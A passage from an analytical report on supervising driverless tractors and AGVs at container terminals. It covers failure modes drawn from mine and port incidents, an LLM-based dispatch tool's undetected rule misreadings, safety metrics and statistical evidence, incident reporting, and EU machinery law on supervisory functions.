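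The portable stop device would suit ports well because the person in danger is often the first to notice it. At Wilpinjong, that person had to find a free radio channel and explain the problem to someone who was busy with another machine. The accident happened even though there were only three vehicles to supervise, so a low supervision ratio does not remove the need for vehicles that can detect what is behind them.

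Sensors that stop vehicles too often cause a different problem. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes how a warehouse coordinator at a bottled-water company was killed in December 2015 when the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on him. Strips of plastic torn from pallet wrapping often blocked the forklifts' sensors there. Each blockage gives someone a reason to walk up to a machine that may start again. A supervisor can't prevent each stop, but can notice that the fault keeps recurring and have someone deal with the wrapping.

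A fence protects people better than sensors or supervisors do, but an "automated operation zone" may not have one. China's Ministry of Transport, in its guideline for automated container terminals, defines such a zone as one with either isolation facilities or safety control measures. A supervisor has to know which of these a zone has before relying on it to be empty.

### Slippery roads

Sometimes the vehicle detects everything it should and still cannot stop. In July 2017 an empty truck was driving down a curved ramp in a Western Australian mine at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost their grip. It slowed to 9 km/h, left its path, braked hard and slid into an earth bank. The event took nine seconds. Engineers found that the truck had operated as designed, and the first findings suggested that the ramp was too wet. Mines spray water on their ramps to keep down dust.

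Nine seconds is too short for a control room to diagnose a skid, and braking harder may not have been the right response. Someone had a chance to prevent the skid earlier, by lowering the speed limit on the wet ramp. But control room staff cannot see the road surface, so, as Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out, they depend on people in the field to describe it. After another collision in 2019, the state regulator told Fully Loaded, an Australian transport publication, that it was critical to verify local conditions.

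Port pavements give better grip than mine ramps, but vehicles can still lose grip in rain or on ice or spilled oil. As in mines, people can catch this failure, provided a yard attendant reports the conditions and the supervisor has the authority to slow the whole fleet.

### Vehicles that are not where they seem to be

Driverless vehicles usually combine several ways of working out their position, because each has a weakness. At HHLA's Altenwerder terminal in Hamburg, transponders lie 2 metres apart in a grid, and between them the AGV works out its movement from its own acceleration, according to HHLA's *A career review of AGVs*.

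An error in measured acceleration grows with the square of the time. If the sensor reads b too high for t seconds, the position is wrong by

error = ½ × b × t²

Suppose an AGV travelling at 18 km/h has an acceleration error of 0.05 m/s². It reaches the next transponder in 0.4 seconds, when its position error is only about 4 millimetres. If it went 20 seconds without finding a transponder, the position error would be 10 metres. A well-designed vehicle would stop long before that, because it can detect that an expected transponder is missing.

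A tractor that navigates by lidar has no such grid. It matches its surroundings to a map, and those surroundings change as cranes stack and remove containers. An uncorrected heading error of one degree moves a tractor almost 90 centimetres sideways over 50 metres, which could take it into the next lane.

The control room's map is little help in catching a position error if it displays the position that the vehicle reports. The vehicle's symbol is then wrong by the same amount, so the supervisor sees a tractor in the middle of its lane. A geofence can have the same weakness if it uses the reported position, as the one in Auckland may have done. The vehicle therefore has to compare two independent measurements of its position and stop if they disagree. A supervisor can help only with separate information, such as the view from a fixed camera, or by noticing over several days that many vehicles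 lose their position at the same corner.

Attackers can jam or spoof satellite positioning. A jammer drowns out the weak satellite signals. The receiver usually detects the loss, so the vehicle switches to its other sensors or stops, and the supervisor gets an alarm. Spoofing is harder to notice because the attacker sends false signals that look real, and the receiver reports a wrong position as reliable. AGVs that follow transponders are immune to both. Vehicles that depend on satellites may stop all over the terminal at once, and a supervisor then has to deal with the queue.

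### Lost connections and vehicles that restart

A supervisor can easily notice that a vehicle has lost its network connection, and the vehicle is normally designed to handle the loss. Ports can expect connection problems. Muthakana and colleagues give the example of signals reflecting off a port's metal structures and degrading the network. The greater danger often comes later, when people approach the stopped vehicle or the connection returns.

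*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (DMIRS, 2021), from Western Australia's mining regulator, describes a near miss at an open-pit mine in December 2019. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. The mine sent two operators to drive them away manually. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and could not start by themselves.

In fact both trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the control system keeps trucks out of a virtual safety bubble around any such vehicle. Staff deactivated the disconnected vehicles to clear up the problem. When they deactivated the last one, its bubble disappeared and the trucks could move again. Both sounded their horns twice and drove off just as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out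 of the way as the truck drove past.

The confusion was between two modes. The trucks were in "exception" mode, in which a truck brakes but can start moving again by itself when the problem clears. Only a "suspended" truck was safe to approach. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not look at them, and the trucks did not detect the people beside them. DMIRS also thought that earlier network problems might have made the staff less alert to the danger.

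The regulator told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck, make those states recognisable in the field, and train and assess the staff who board the trucks. Mines also had to assess the risks before letting anyone override a safety control, and to consider moving stopped trucks remotely to avoid sending people out.

The same applies in ports. If one tractor breaks down in a lane, the healthy tractors behind it stop and wait. A mechanic who walks between them is in danger, because most of them will drive on as soon as a supervisor, trying to help, clears the first one. Before touching a tractor, the mechanic should therefore immobilise it at the vehicle itself, in a way that nobody in the control room can undo. The emergency stop rods on Hong Kong's trucks could serve this purpose if they can be released only by someone on the ground.

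Two collisions also followed lost connections. In February 2019, a truck in Western Australia stopped reversing when its wireless connection dropped, then backed into a parked truck after the connection returned. The company's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think some kind of communication error was involved. At the Goonyella mine in Queensland, a driverless truck ran into an excavator. Australia's Mining Monthly reports that the chief inspector found no defects in the equipment and that the inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after a communications outage.

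People can also be mistaken about who is driving. In June 2014 a driver who was calibrating a truck accidentally switched it to manual mode, and 15 seconds later it drove up an earth bank. In October 2018 a worker restarted a truck and drove it up a ramp into the path of a driverless one. The truck took some time to begin transmitting its position, and nothing in the cab warned the driver of the delay. Every component had worked as intended. Ports can prevent this kind of collision by keeping the lane closed until the control system receives the position of the vehicle someone is about to drive.

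### Wrong orders from the fleet software

A driverless vehicle can carry out an order perfectly even when the order is wrong. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision of this kind on a night shift in August 2014. A control room operator directed a truck to turn right at an intersection and loop around to line up under an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told the drivers who used the road.

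The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and detected an oncoming water cart too late to avoid it. The cart's driver tried to get out of the way but suffered minor injuries.

The control room operator had no obvious reason to hesitate, because the screen showed the loop as ready for use. The operator would have had to know what the road looked like to notice the mistake. WorkSafe WA blamed inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. A port could guard against the same mistake by keeping every new lane closed in the software until someone on site has checked the signs and markings against the map.

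The water cart had a screen that displayed the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. Other drivers with such screens have had near misses. One misread a truck's location at night and stopped three metres short of it. Another came within about four metres of a truck because he was looking at the screen, which was between the front seats, instead of at the road. Ports that give hauliers similar displays should treat them as an aid and still mark the lanes clearly.

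Drivers may also come to rely on driverless vehicles to stop for them. In January 2018, a light vehicle failed to give way at a junction in a mine and passed less than 10 metres in front of a driverless truck, which braked. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to brake. That trust could be fatal on a wet road. A supervisor cannot prevent an individual case, but could see from the vehicles' braking records whether drivers at a port regularly cut in front of them.

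In May 2018, a driverless drilling rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were drilling, because someone had entered an incorrect boundary for it. Workers saw it coming and called the control room, and the operator stopped it about 15 metres from a crewed drill. People caught the mistake in time because the rig was slow, the cones made the mistake visible and the workers got through at once, whereas at Wilpinjong the call got through too late. Terminals should mark software boundaries on the ground as well, because people working beside a boundary are the most likely to notice that it is wrong.

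### PortAgent: dispatching rules written by a language model

Specialists normally adapt a terminal's dispatching software to its roads, vehicles and rules. In *PortAgent*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do this work. Their system uses a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in four roles: retrieving a worked example, formulating the problem mathematically, writing the program and correcting its own errors.

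The task was to plan routes for 30 simulated AGVs on a network of 20 locations. The program had to minimise the total distance

Z = Σ dᵢⱼ × xᵥᵢⱼ, added up over all vehicles v and road segments (i, j)

Here dᵢⱼ is the length of a segment, and xᵥᵢⱼ is 1 if vehicle v uses that segment and 0 otherwise. Other equations ensure that every vehicle leaves its starting point and arrives at its destination.

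Each test added one of three local rules: a road was closed, an extra-tall AGV could not pass under a low bridge, or a container with dangerous goods had to follow a set route. The researchers created five versions of each rule and described each version in everyday, engineering and mathematical language, which made 45 tests.

PortAgent had two checks of its own. It examined the program's structure, then ran the program in an isolated environment. If either step produced an error, the model diagnosed the cause and tried again, making at most three attempts. The success rate fell from 93% to 33% without the correction loop, and to 27% without the worked examples.

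All 45 final programs ran without errors, but three gave wrong answers because the model had misinterpreted the rule. In one, it confined a vehicle's entire journey to the dangerous goods route, which was meant to be only part of the trip. PortAgent did not detect any of the three errors. The researchers found them by comparing the results with those of a human specialist who had solved every case separately.

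The specialist's solutions revealed the errors, although Hu and colleagues conclude that their system removes the need for specialists. The system took an average of 83 seconds for work that they say otherwise takes hours or days. The model solved 13 of 15 cases in everyday language, 14 in engineering language and all 15 in mathematical language. The researchers found no significant difference between these results, but they could hardly have detected one with so few cases.

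The benchmark could also miss errors because it compared only total distances. A program that ignored the height limit would still pass if the extra-tall AGV's shortest route did not go under the bridge, because the total would be correct. The tests set no limit on how many vehicles could use a road at once and involved no real vehicles, so they provide little evidence about safety in traffic.

Newer language models would probably misread fewer rules, but a program can still run and follow the wrong ones. A port could add a simple, separate check that rejects any route through a closed road or under a bridge that is too low. It could also have a person read the rules back in plain language before the program goes live. Once the program is running, a supervisor would have to know every local rule to notice that a tractor carrying dangerous goods had taken the wrong road, and would have to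 notice before the tractor arrived.

### Handoffs between vehicles and cranes

When a crane loads or unloads a driverless vehicle, each machine needs a signal that the other has finished. Besides the misplaced stops and early restarts described earlier, the crane may begin to lift a container that is still fastened to the vehicle, which could tip the vehicle or swing the load.

An accident at Maasvlakte II, described in a Rijksoverheid release, shows how quickly a half-fastened container becomes dangerous. Lashers were securing containers on the *Maersk Palermo* when the crane failed to seat one properly on one side. The crane lifted the container to try again, but did so too quickly. The fastened side suddenly came free, and the container swung. No driverless vehicle was involved, but a container caught on one corner of a trailer could behave the same way.

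In Hong Kong, the driverless trucks exchange real-time data with the cranes so that the trucks stop accurately, the operator told The Standard. A terminal's control systems also need an interlock. It keeps the vehicle still until the crane signals that it has released the container and is clear, and it prevents the crane from lifting at full speed until the container is free of the vehicle. If a confirmation signal doesn't arrive, both machines should wait.

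The crane operator is better placed than the tractors' supervisor to notice a snagged container, and can stop the lift directly. The supervisor's main job comes afterwards, when both machines are waiting and the ship is falling behind. Before pressing a button to skip the missing confirmation and get them moving, the supervisor should get the crane operator or someone on the quay to confirm that the container is free, because skipping it would also switch off the protection while something is wrong.

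### Bad updates and cyberattacks

A software update can put the same new fault into every vehicle at once. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that mines spend considerable effort testing updates before installing them, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. Terminals that receive updates over the network from a distant supplier are in a similar position.

Trying an update on a few vehicles first limits the damage, but only reveals faults that are fairly common. Suppose a new fault appears on average once in 200 running hours. Two tractors that each work 20 hours a day would together reach 200 hours in five days, with a 63% chance that the fault appears at least once. A fleet of 100 would reach the same total in two hours. Supervisors are useful during such a trial if they know which tractors have the new software and can return them to the old version. Without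 that information, an odd movement caused by the update looks like a problem with one vehicle.

Some cyberattacks are easier to notice than others. Ransomware, which locks a company out of its own computers, is obvious within minutes. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware disrupted APM Terminals' sites around the world, including Maasvlakte II. In July 2023 ransomware disabled the terminal operating system at Nagoya in Japan and stopped container handling for more than two days. There is no public evidence that the attackers in either case tried to steer a vehicle.

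An attacker who changed orders, positions or camera images could be more dangerous, because the supervisor's screen might look normal. Felixstowe's private 5G network, which FleetPoint describes as secure, gives outsiders fewer ways in than a public one, but it would not stop someone who used a stolen password or an infected update from a supplier. The vehicle should accept only commands it can authenticate, and its protective stop should work without the network, so that a false order cannot make it drive into someone. Supervisors who suspect an attack also need a way to halt the fleet without using the affected system.

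The table gives the defence that has to act first against each failure mode, and what remains for the supervisor.

| Failure mode | First defence | What a supervisor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed person or object, closed area | Site layout | Keep vehicles away from people who have entered |
| Missed person or object, mixed traffic | Vehicle | Act on repeated near misses |
| Slippery surface | Person | Lower the speed limit before vehicles arrive |
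| Wrong position | Vehicle | Compare with a fixed camera, look for repeated errors |
| Jammed satellite signal | Vehicle | Manage the stopped fleet |
| Lost network | Vehicle | Control the restart |
| Wrong order | Software | Stop the vehicle if the error is visible early |
| Faulty crane handoff | Software | Refuse to skip a missing confirmation |
| Confusion over manual or automatic mode | Person | Hold all vehicles until people are clear |
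| Bad update | Software | Report odd behaviour and withdraw the update |
| Cyberattack | Software | Halt the fleet by a separate route |

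## Evidence needed before supervision is reduced

Before a terminal operator removes the safety driver or gives a remote supervisor more vehicles, it needs to know which accidents that person has been preventing. Operators and suppliers mostly publish productivity figures, which rarely show this.

### What the usual measures leave out

Availability is the share of planned working time in which a vehicle is fit to work. According to the US National Academies, the military, telecommunications and electronics industries developed ways to calculate it from the time between failures and related quantities. The simplest version is

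availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

A tractor that breaks down once in 20 hours and takes 12 minutes to recover is available 99% of the time. So is a tractor that stops 12 times in that time for a minute each, although it needs a person far more often. Availability also depends on the people who get vehicles moving again. According to Szelei and Uibokant, Fernride was aiming for 99% automation but nearly 100% availability at Muuga, with people handling the cases the tractors could not.

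The autonomy rate is the share of driving that a vehicle does without a person. Operators can measure it by distance, time or trips. Suppose a tractor covers 200 kilometres in 20 hours, over 60 trips, and needs help once on each of 12 trips. In 11 cases, a person only approves a path or a restart. In the other case, a person spends four minutes driving the tractor 200 metres past a broken-down lorry with a mechanic beside it.

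| Measure | Result for the day |
|---|---|
| Distance driven without a person | 99.9% |
| Time driven without a person | 99.7% |
| Trips completed without help | 80% |
| Interventions per hour | 0.6 |

All four figures are correct, but none of them shows that a person was driving at the most dangerous moment of the day. The last 1% at Muuga could be similar. Fernride notes that the tractors there pass railway tracks and the area where vehicles drive on and off ships, and a mistake in either place could be serious.

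Interventions per hour is a better measure of how much a vehicle depends on people, provided the operator counts the vehicle's requests for help separately from the times a supervisor stepped in without one. A request means the vehicle detected its problem. When a supervisor stops a tractor that has not requested help, the tractor may have failed to detect a danger, so one such stop can matter more than a hundred requests. The intervention rate can fall even if the vehicles have not improved, because supervisors with more vehicles to watch notice less and may step in less often.

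TIC 4.0, a group that sets data standards for port terminals, has a related measure. Its *Frequency of Unplanned Assignment Interruption (FUAI)* counts the unplanned equipment faults that interrupt a job. Each terminal chooses its own reporting window, such as a week or a ship's visit. The count is useful for following one fleet over time, but comparing two terminals also requires the number of vehicles and the hours they worked. It probably excludes cases where a tractor needs help because a lorry is blocking its lane, since the tractor itself has no fault.

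Westwell's *How Autonomous Truck Fleets Ensure 24/7 Efficiency and Safety* describes the sensing on its Felixstowe tractors as supporting "zero-incident" operation, but does not give a count of incidents or define the term, which could cover anything from a scraped container to a death. It also reports that the first vehicles had passed 660 days of routine work, but that figure is of little use without the number of vehicles. At 20 hours a day, it would be about 26,000 vehicle-hours for two tractors and 449,000 for 34.

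Large totals can also come from a different kind of work. HTEC and Embotech (2026) report that Embotech's systems move more than 2,500 vehicles a day. The company does not give separate figures for its two systems, one of which moves vehicles around car factories and distribution centres using equipment installed at the site. Since Maasvlakte II had only ten Embotech tractors in April 2026, the factories and distribution centres probably account for nearly all of the total.

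### Eurogate's trials at Wilhelmshaven and Hamburg

Suppliers often report how many test cases a vehicle has passed. Eurogate, a German terminal operator, spent six months testing Embotech's driverless tractor at its Wilhelmshaven terminal. EVMagz reports that the tractor passed all 18 tasks the partners had set in advance. It reversed and stopped under quay cranes with centimetre precision, worked with rail cranes, drove among conventional vehicles and people, and navigated without satellite signals. It also received its orders automatically through the terminal's control system.

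The published evidence supports only the claim that the tractor could do 18 tasks, not the partners' conclusion that the system was ready for continuous use. EVMagz does not report the number of attempts, hours or interventions, so it is unclear how often the tractor failed before it passed, or how much help it had.

Some of the trial conditions may also have been artificial. Before the trial, ICT Group, which supplied the software linking the tractor to the terminal operating system, announced that the tests would include "(simulated)" stacks served by automatic cranes. Eurogate has since ordered four automatic cranes for Wilhelmshaven, but they are not due until the second quarter of 2028, according to PortNews' *Eurogate orders four automated cranes for Wilhelmshaven*.

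Eurogate and Embotech designed their second trial, in Hamburg, to test performance in daily work. The tractors were to carry containers between the rail and container terminals in lanes shared with human drivers. They also had a new device that automatically connects a trailer's air, power and data lines, a job that otherwise requires a person to go between the vehicles. The partners planned to assess throughput, availability and process stability, according to EIN Presswire.

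Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the trial began at the end of January 2026 and was to last six months, so it should have ended around the end of July. No results seem to have appeared in the English or German trade press by early December. Eurogate's crane order includes an option for four more cranes in Hamburg, which suggests continued interest in automation there but doesn't show how the tractors performed.

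Throughput is worth testing because automation can reduce it, at least for a time. HHLA, a competitor of Eurogate, handled 7.7% fewer containers at its Hamburg terminals in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. Strong attributes the fall partly to the introduction of more automation, but also to strikes, bad weather and changes in trade. Because so many things affect a terminal's total, it is a poor measure of how well the vehicles perform. Eurogate would learn more by comparing driverless and conventional tractors on the same route in the same weeks.

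To justify less supervision, Eurogate would have to show good results in Hamburg and also report how often people stepped in, why, and what would probably have happened if they hadn't. Without that information, a tractor's high throughput and availability could be due to people repeatedly stepping in.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case consists of a specific claim, an argument for it, evidence for each step of the argument, and the conditions under which all of this holds. The Auckland project team could not make such a case.

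A port could claim that on one route, at up to 25 km/h, one supervisor can oversee four tractors with no more risk to people in the lane than if each tractor had its own supervisor. A general claim that the tractors are safe would be too vague to test.

The argument then has to cover every hazard on the route. For a person who steps out from behind a container, the argument might be that a supervisor could not react in time, so the tractor has to stop by itself whatever the ratio of tractors to supervisors. The evidence would be stopping tests with loaded tractors on wet ground. For a spill that the sensors cannot detect, the argument might be that yard attendants report spills and the supervisor closes the lane. The evidence would be records of how quickly attendants reported past spills and supervisors acted on the reports.

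A certificate for the vehicle can be part of the evidence, but it does not cover the attendants or the route. Embotech's certificate supports a claim about the tractor's design. In announcing it, the company wrote that large-scale autonomous logistics was now "safe and proven in production". By November 2025, only five of the tractors at Maasvlakte II had finished their site tests.

The case lapses when its conditions are no longer met. In the example, this would happen if the port raised the speed limit, moved twist-lock work beside the lane or gave the supervisor a fifth tractor. A new version of the perception software would also invalidate the stopping tests until engineers showed that the change could not affect them. Some conditions involve numbers that the port has to keep checking. If the case assumes three requests an hour from each tractor and the real figure is six, the supervisor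 may be too busy to close the lane when someone reports a spill.

A port should decide in advance who checks that the conditions assumed in its safety case still hold, and who can suspend operations when one of them fails. Otherwise, the port may keep relying on a safety case that no longer matches the terminal.

Companies write their own safety cases and can choose the evidence that suits them. An outside reviewer helps if they look for missing hazards as well as checking the paperwork. At the Port of Tyne, in north-east England, the technology company Oxa and its partners have converted a terminal tractor to drive itself. Zenzic's *P-CAL Case Study* reports that Newcastle University leads the independent evaluation, including trial design and data analysis. This is better than leaving the evaluation to the supplier, although the university is also a partner in the project.

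### What 36,000 hours without a serious incident prove

Suppose ten driverless vehicles each run 20 hours a day for 180 days, a total of 36,000 vehicle-hours, and have no serious incident. Their true incident rate could be zero, or they could have been lucky. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is, by convention, the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives

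λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

If ten vehicles run for a total of 36,000 hours in six months without a serious incident, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at about one per 12,000 hours. The true rate may be much lower, but this record cannot rule out an average of one serious incident every two months. At the same hourly rate, a fleet of 100 would have one every six days.

The limit of one serious incident per 12,000 hours needs to be compared with the rate for human drivers. No port seems to have published that rate for its conventional tractors, so this example uses an invented figure of one per 50,000 hours. A driverless fleet that was twice as dangerous would still have a 24% chance of completing 36,000 hours without a serious incident. To show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than the human drivers, the fleet would need 150,000 hours without one, which would take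 ten vehicles more than two years. A single serious incident in the first 36,000 hours would worsen the limit to one per 7,600.

This method is impractical for rarer failures. To show from experience alone that a safety function fails dangerously no more than once in a million hours, ten tractors would have to work 20 hours a day for about 41 years without such a failure. Assessors therefore rely on design analysis and component tests for these functions. A port's operating record is more useful for revealing hazards that the designers did not consider.

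The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If a major software update arrives halfway through the 180 days, the new version will have run for only 18,000 hours by the end, so its limit is one incident per 6,000 hours. Some of the earlier evidence, such as the brakes' record, still counts, but how much depends on what the update changed.

Trans.info reports that Felixstowe's third batch of tractors will have upgraded cameras and lidar, and the port plans to fit improvements from the second batch to the original 34. Better sensors probably make the tractors safer, but the fleet's earlier record cannot show by how much.

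A change of route can weaken the inference just as much. Laem Chabang has more experience with these tractors than most ports, but WorldCargo News reports that its terminal completely redesigned its working methods, paired the tractors with remotely controlled cranes and moved twist-lock work away from the quay cranes. A port that uses the same tractors but leaves lashers beside the lane cannot use Laem Chabang's record as evidence that those lashers are safe.

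Hours are also a crude measure of how much danger a fleet has faced. If a mechanic crouched in a tractor's path only 20 times in the 36,000 hours, and the tractor stopped every time, it could still fail in up to 14% of such cases. A port can collect cases much faster by staging the encounter with a dummy on a closed lane. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, provided that the dummy and the conditions are realistic. By the same calculation, if the Wilhelmshaven tractor had performed each of its 18 tasks ten times without a mistake, the failure rate for any one task could still be as high as 26%.

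Actual fleets often have less experience than the example. Li reports in *First AI driverless trucks deployed to tackle Hong Kong port labour shortage* that the six trucks in Hong Kong handled more than 8,000 container movements between January and the day the operator showed them to the press. Even if no movement involved a serious incident, the upper limit on the serious incident rate would be about one in 2,700 movements.

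### Why ports keep incident records private

After Felixstowe announced in November 2025 that new tractors had arrived, a local news site asked the port whether its existing 34 had had any safety incidents. *Port of Felixstowe expands automation but silent on jobs* reports that the port replied nearly a month later and declined to comment. The public therefore has no safety record for one of Europe's largest fleets of driverless tractors in mixed traffic. The port's silence does not suggest that there were incidents, since it also declined to answer questions about job losses, consultation and cost.

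Ports have understandable reasons to keep incident records confidential. An admission can affect a compensation claim or an official investigation, and details may identify an injured worker. Contracts with suppliers may restrict what a port can publish about a vehicle's performance. A port that records every scraped container will look worse than one that records only injuries if both publish their records. Staff may also report fewer near misses if they expect to read about them in the press.

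These are good reasons to withhold names and details of open cases, but much weaker reasons to withhold totals. A port could publish the number of collisions, injuries and near misses each year, with its definitions and the hours its vehicles worked, without discussing any single event. It could give its unions more detail in confidence. Unite told Truck & Driver that it would monitor the situation at Felixstowe very carefully. To do that properly, it needs to see the incident records.

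Shared reporting would help the ports too, because serious incidents are too rare for one port to learn much from its own. If ten ports with similar vehicles and working conditions each had 36,000 hours without a serious incident, the upper limit on their combined rate of serious incidents would be one per 120,000 hours. Ports would also learn of faults sooner. Westwell's tractors work in Thailand, Abu Dhabi and Felixstowe, so a software fault that causes a near miss in one port may be present in the others. Western Australia's mining regulator already publishes summaries that let mines learn from each other's accidents.

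Anonymity would be hard to maintain, because so few ports run driverless fleets that readers could often guess where an incident happened. A neutral body could collect the reports, send urgent warnings privately to operators and unions, and publish only combined totals. For each event, it would need the vehicle type, the software version, what people nearby were doing, whether anyone intervened, and how many vehicles the supervisor was overseeing at the time. It would also need each port's vehicle-hours. Whether ports should have to take part is partly a legal question.

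### From a safety driver to higher ratios

Removing the safety driver is the largest step in reducing supervision, because a person in the cab can sometimes brake in time when someone walks into the lane. A remote supervisor usually can't, so going from one supervisor per tractor to one for every four removes little protection against sudden dangers. It mainly affects how supervisors respond to slower dangers, such as a spill, and how long a stopped tractor waits for help. The table sets out one possible path to reduced supervision.

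| Stage | Evidence needed before moving on |
|---|---|
| Site tests with a safety driver | Repeated stops for dummies, loaded and empty, in wet and dry conditions; safe response to a lost connection |
| Daily work on one route with a safety driver | Review of every takeover; no unexplained movements; enough hours since the last major software change |
| Empty cab, one remote supervisor per tractor | No serious dangers that only the supervisor noticed; restarts that follow the agreed procedure |
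| One supervisor for three or four tractors | Acceptable waits in the busiest hours; a successful drill in which the whole fleet stops |
| Higher ratios | The same checks again at each new ratio, including on night shifts |

Two ports have begun introducing driverless tractors in stages. According to Terberg, the first five tractors at Maasvlakte II went through factory tests and then site tests, which included lane changes, reversing into transfer points and endurance runs in mixed traffic. The terminal now plans to bring the fleet into daily work step by step. Felixstowe tested its first two tractors before putting them to work on a single route, Freight Online reported. Neither port has published the results a tractor must achieve before it moves to the next stage.

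The review of takeovers matters most, because a clean record with a safety driver depends on both the tractor and the driver. Suppose safety drivers took over 40 times in 36,000 hours and nobody was hurt. Engineers replay each case in a simulation and find that the tractor would have stopped by itself in 38 cases but hit someone in the other two. The port should count those two cases as serious incidents when it decides whether to remove the driver. The upper limit on the rate of serious incidents then rises from one per 12,000 hours to one per 5,700. Because a simulation can be wrong, doubtful cases should count against the tractor.

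A port also needs to collect baseline data on its human drivers before they leave. At the Port of Tyne, the partners want to follow their single driverless tractor with four, matching the number of conventional vehicles that now do the same work. If the four replace all of those vehicles, no human drivers will be left doing that work for comparison. The evaluators could record the human drivers' collisions, near misses and delays now.

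Evidence that supervisors are coping, rather than a target date, should determine when a terminal moves to a higher ratio of vehicles to supervisors. The target years for higher ratios that Fernride gave to FreightWaves were useful for planning staff and costs. Hong Kong's operator ties its expansion to performance, according to The Standard, but has not said publicly which measures it will use. A terminal could test its supervisors by adding harmless faults to their displays, such as a tractor that appears slightly outside its lane, and counting how many they notice at each ratio.

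Operators may object that reducing supervision this way would take years, while human drivers continue to have accidents. The objection has some force, especially for a port with no room for a fence. Staged encounters, shared data and a larger fleet in the early stages would shorten the wait. A terminal can also reduce supervision first on a fenced route with few visitors, where it needs less evidence about pedestrians than on a busy quay.

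Terminals must also be able to return to the previous stage of supervision, for example after an unexplained movement or a major update. This is easy if the tractor still has a cab. If it doesn't, the port has to slow the fleet, close the lanes to people or park the tractors, and then it needs drivers and conventional vehicles to move the containers. Ports of Auckland was short of drivers when its automated carriers fell behind. To keep this option, a port therefore has to pay for some spare drivers and vehicles until it has enough evidence that the new arrangement works.

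## Laws, permits and labour agreements on supervision

Laws and labour agreements may prevent a terminal from reducing supervision even when it has good evidence for doing so. Product law sets out what a manufacturer has to build for the supervisor. Workplace law makes terminal operators and other employers responsible for using the vehicles safely, which can oblige them to staff a control room. Where dockworkers have a strong union, a labour agreement may set how many people work in the control room. None of the laws discussed below sets a supervision ratio.

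### The supervisory function in EU law

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUR-Lex's consolidated text of 29 May 2026. It governs the design of machines and, unlike the Directive it replaces, has specific rules for driverless ones. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode in which the machine ensures all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". A tractor that needs a remote supervisor to spot pedestrians does not seem to meet this definition, because a person performs one of those functions.

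Under the Regulation, a supervisor is the person responsible for supervising such a machine. The supervisory function is "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can give limited orders. A driver is responsible for the machine's movement and may guide it by remote control. Someone who releases a stopped tractor is therefore a supervisor, but becomes a driver when they take the steering wheel.

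Section 3.2.4 of Annex III sets out what the supervisory function must do "where relevant", so the manufacturer has some discretion in its risk assessment.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Information | A complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area |
| Alerts | Warning of unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require the supervisor to intervene |
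| Commands | Only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state |
| Conditions for commands | The supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational |
| Supervisory function not active | The machine cannot operate |

The conditions for commands make sense for a restart, because a supervisor should not be able to set a tractor moving when the picture is frozen or the tractor's person detection has failed. But the text attaches the same conditions to all three commands, including stopping. Read literally, it would disable the remote stop when a camera fails, which is when a supervisor may most want it. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and a sensible manufacturer would keep the stop command available at all times.

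The short list of commands does not obviously include drawing a path around a fallen container so that a tractor can finish its delivery. The command to move the tractor to a safe position might cover clearing a rail crossing, but it is less likely to cover continuing the job. A manufacturer that offers such assistance may have to treat it as remote control. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a set time.

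If losing the network connection means that the supervisory function is no longer active, the last requirement in the table appears to forbid a self-driving tractor from finishing its current move. The Regulation does not specify how quickly the tractor must stop, so a manufacturer could probably justify letting the tractor drive clear of a crossing first, but not letting it keep working for ten minutes.

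An active supervisory function does not ensure that anyone is paying attention. Because the section regulates a function of the machine, a live console with nobody at it might satisfy the requirement. The section also does not limit how many machines one person may supervise. The closest rule is a general one on ergonomic design, which requires manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, partly by avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A supplier would find it hard to reconcile this rule with expecting one person to watch eight video feeds for a whole shift.

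Section 3.3 requires the vehicle's control system to perform the safety functions itself, whatever the supervisor orders through the supervisory function. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must also work in an enclosed zone bordered by guards or protective devices, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both. ECT's closed AGV area resembles the first arrangement, and mixed traffic resembles the second. The Regulation also requires that a machine's movements with a trailer create no risk to people, a hazard that the standard for driverless industrial trucks does not cover.

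### Artificial intelligence in safety functions

A tractor that recognises people with a neural network could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. An amendment of 8 July 2026, also published on EUR-Lex, removes most of that overlap and does not change section 3.2.4. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, explains that the European Commission must now write the requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It also confirms that the Regulation itself still applies from 20 January 2027.

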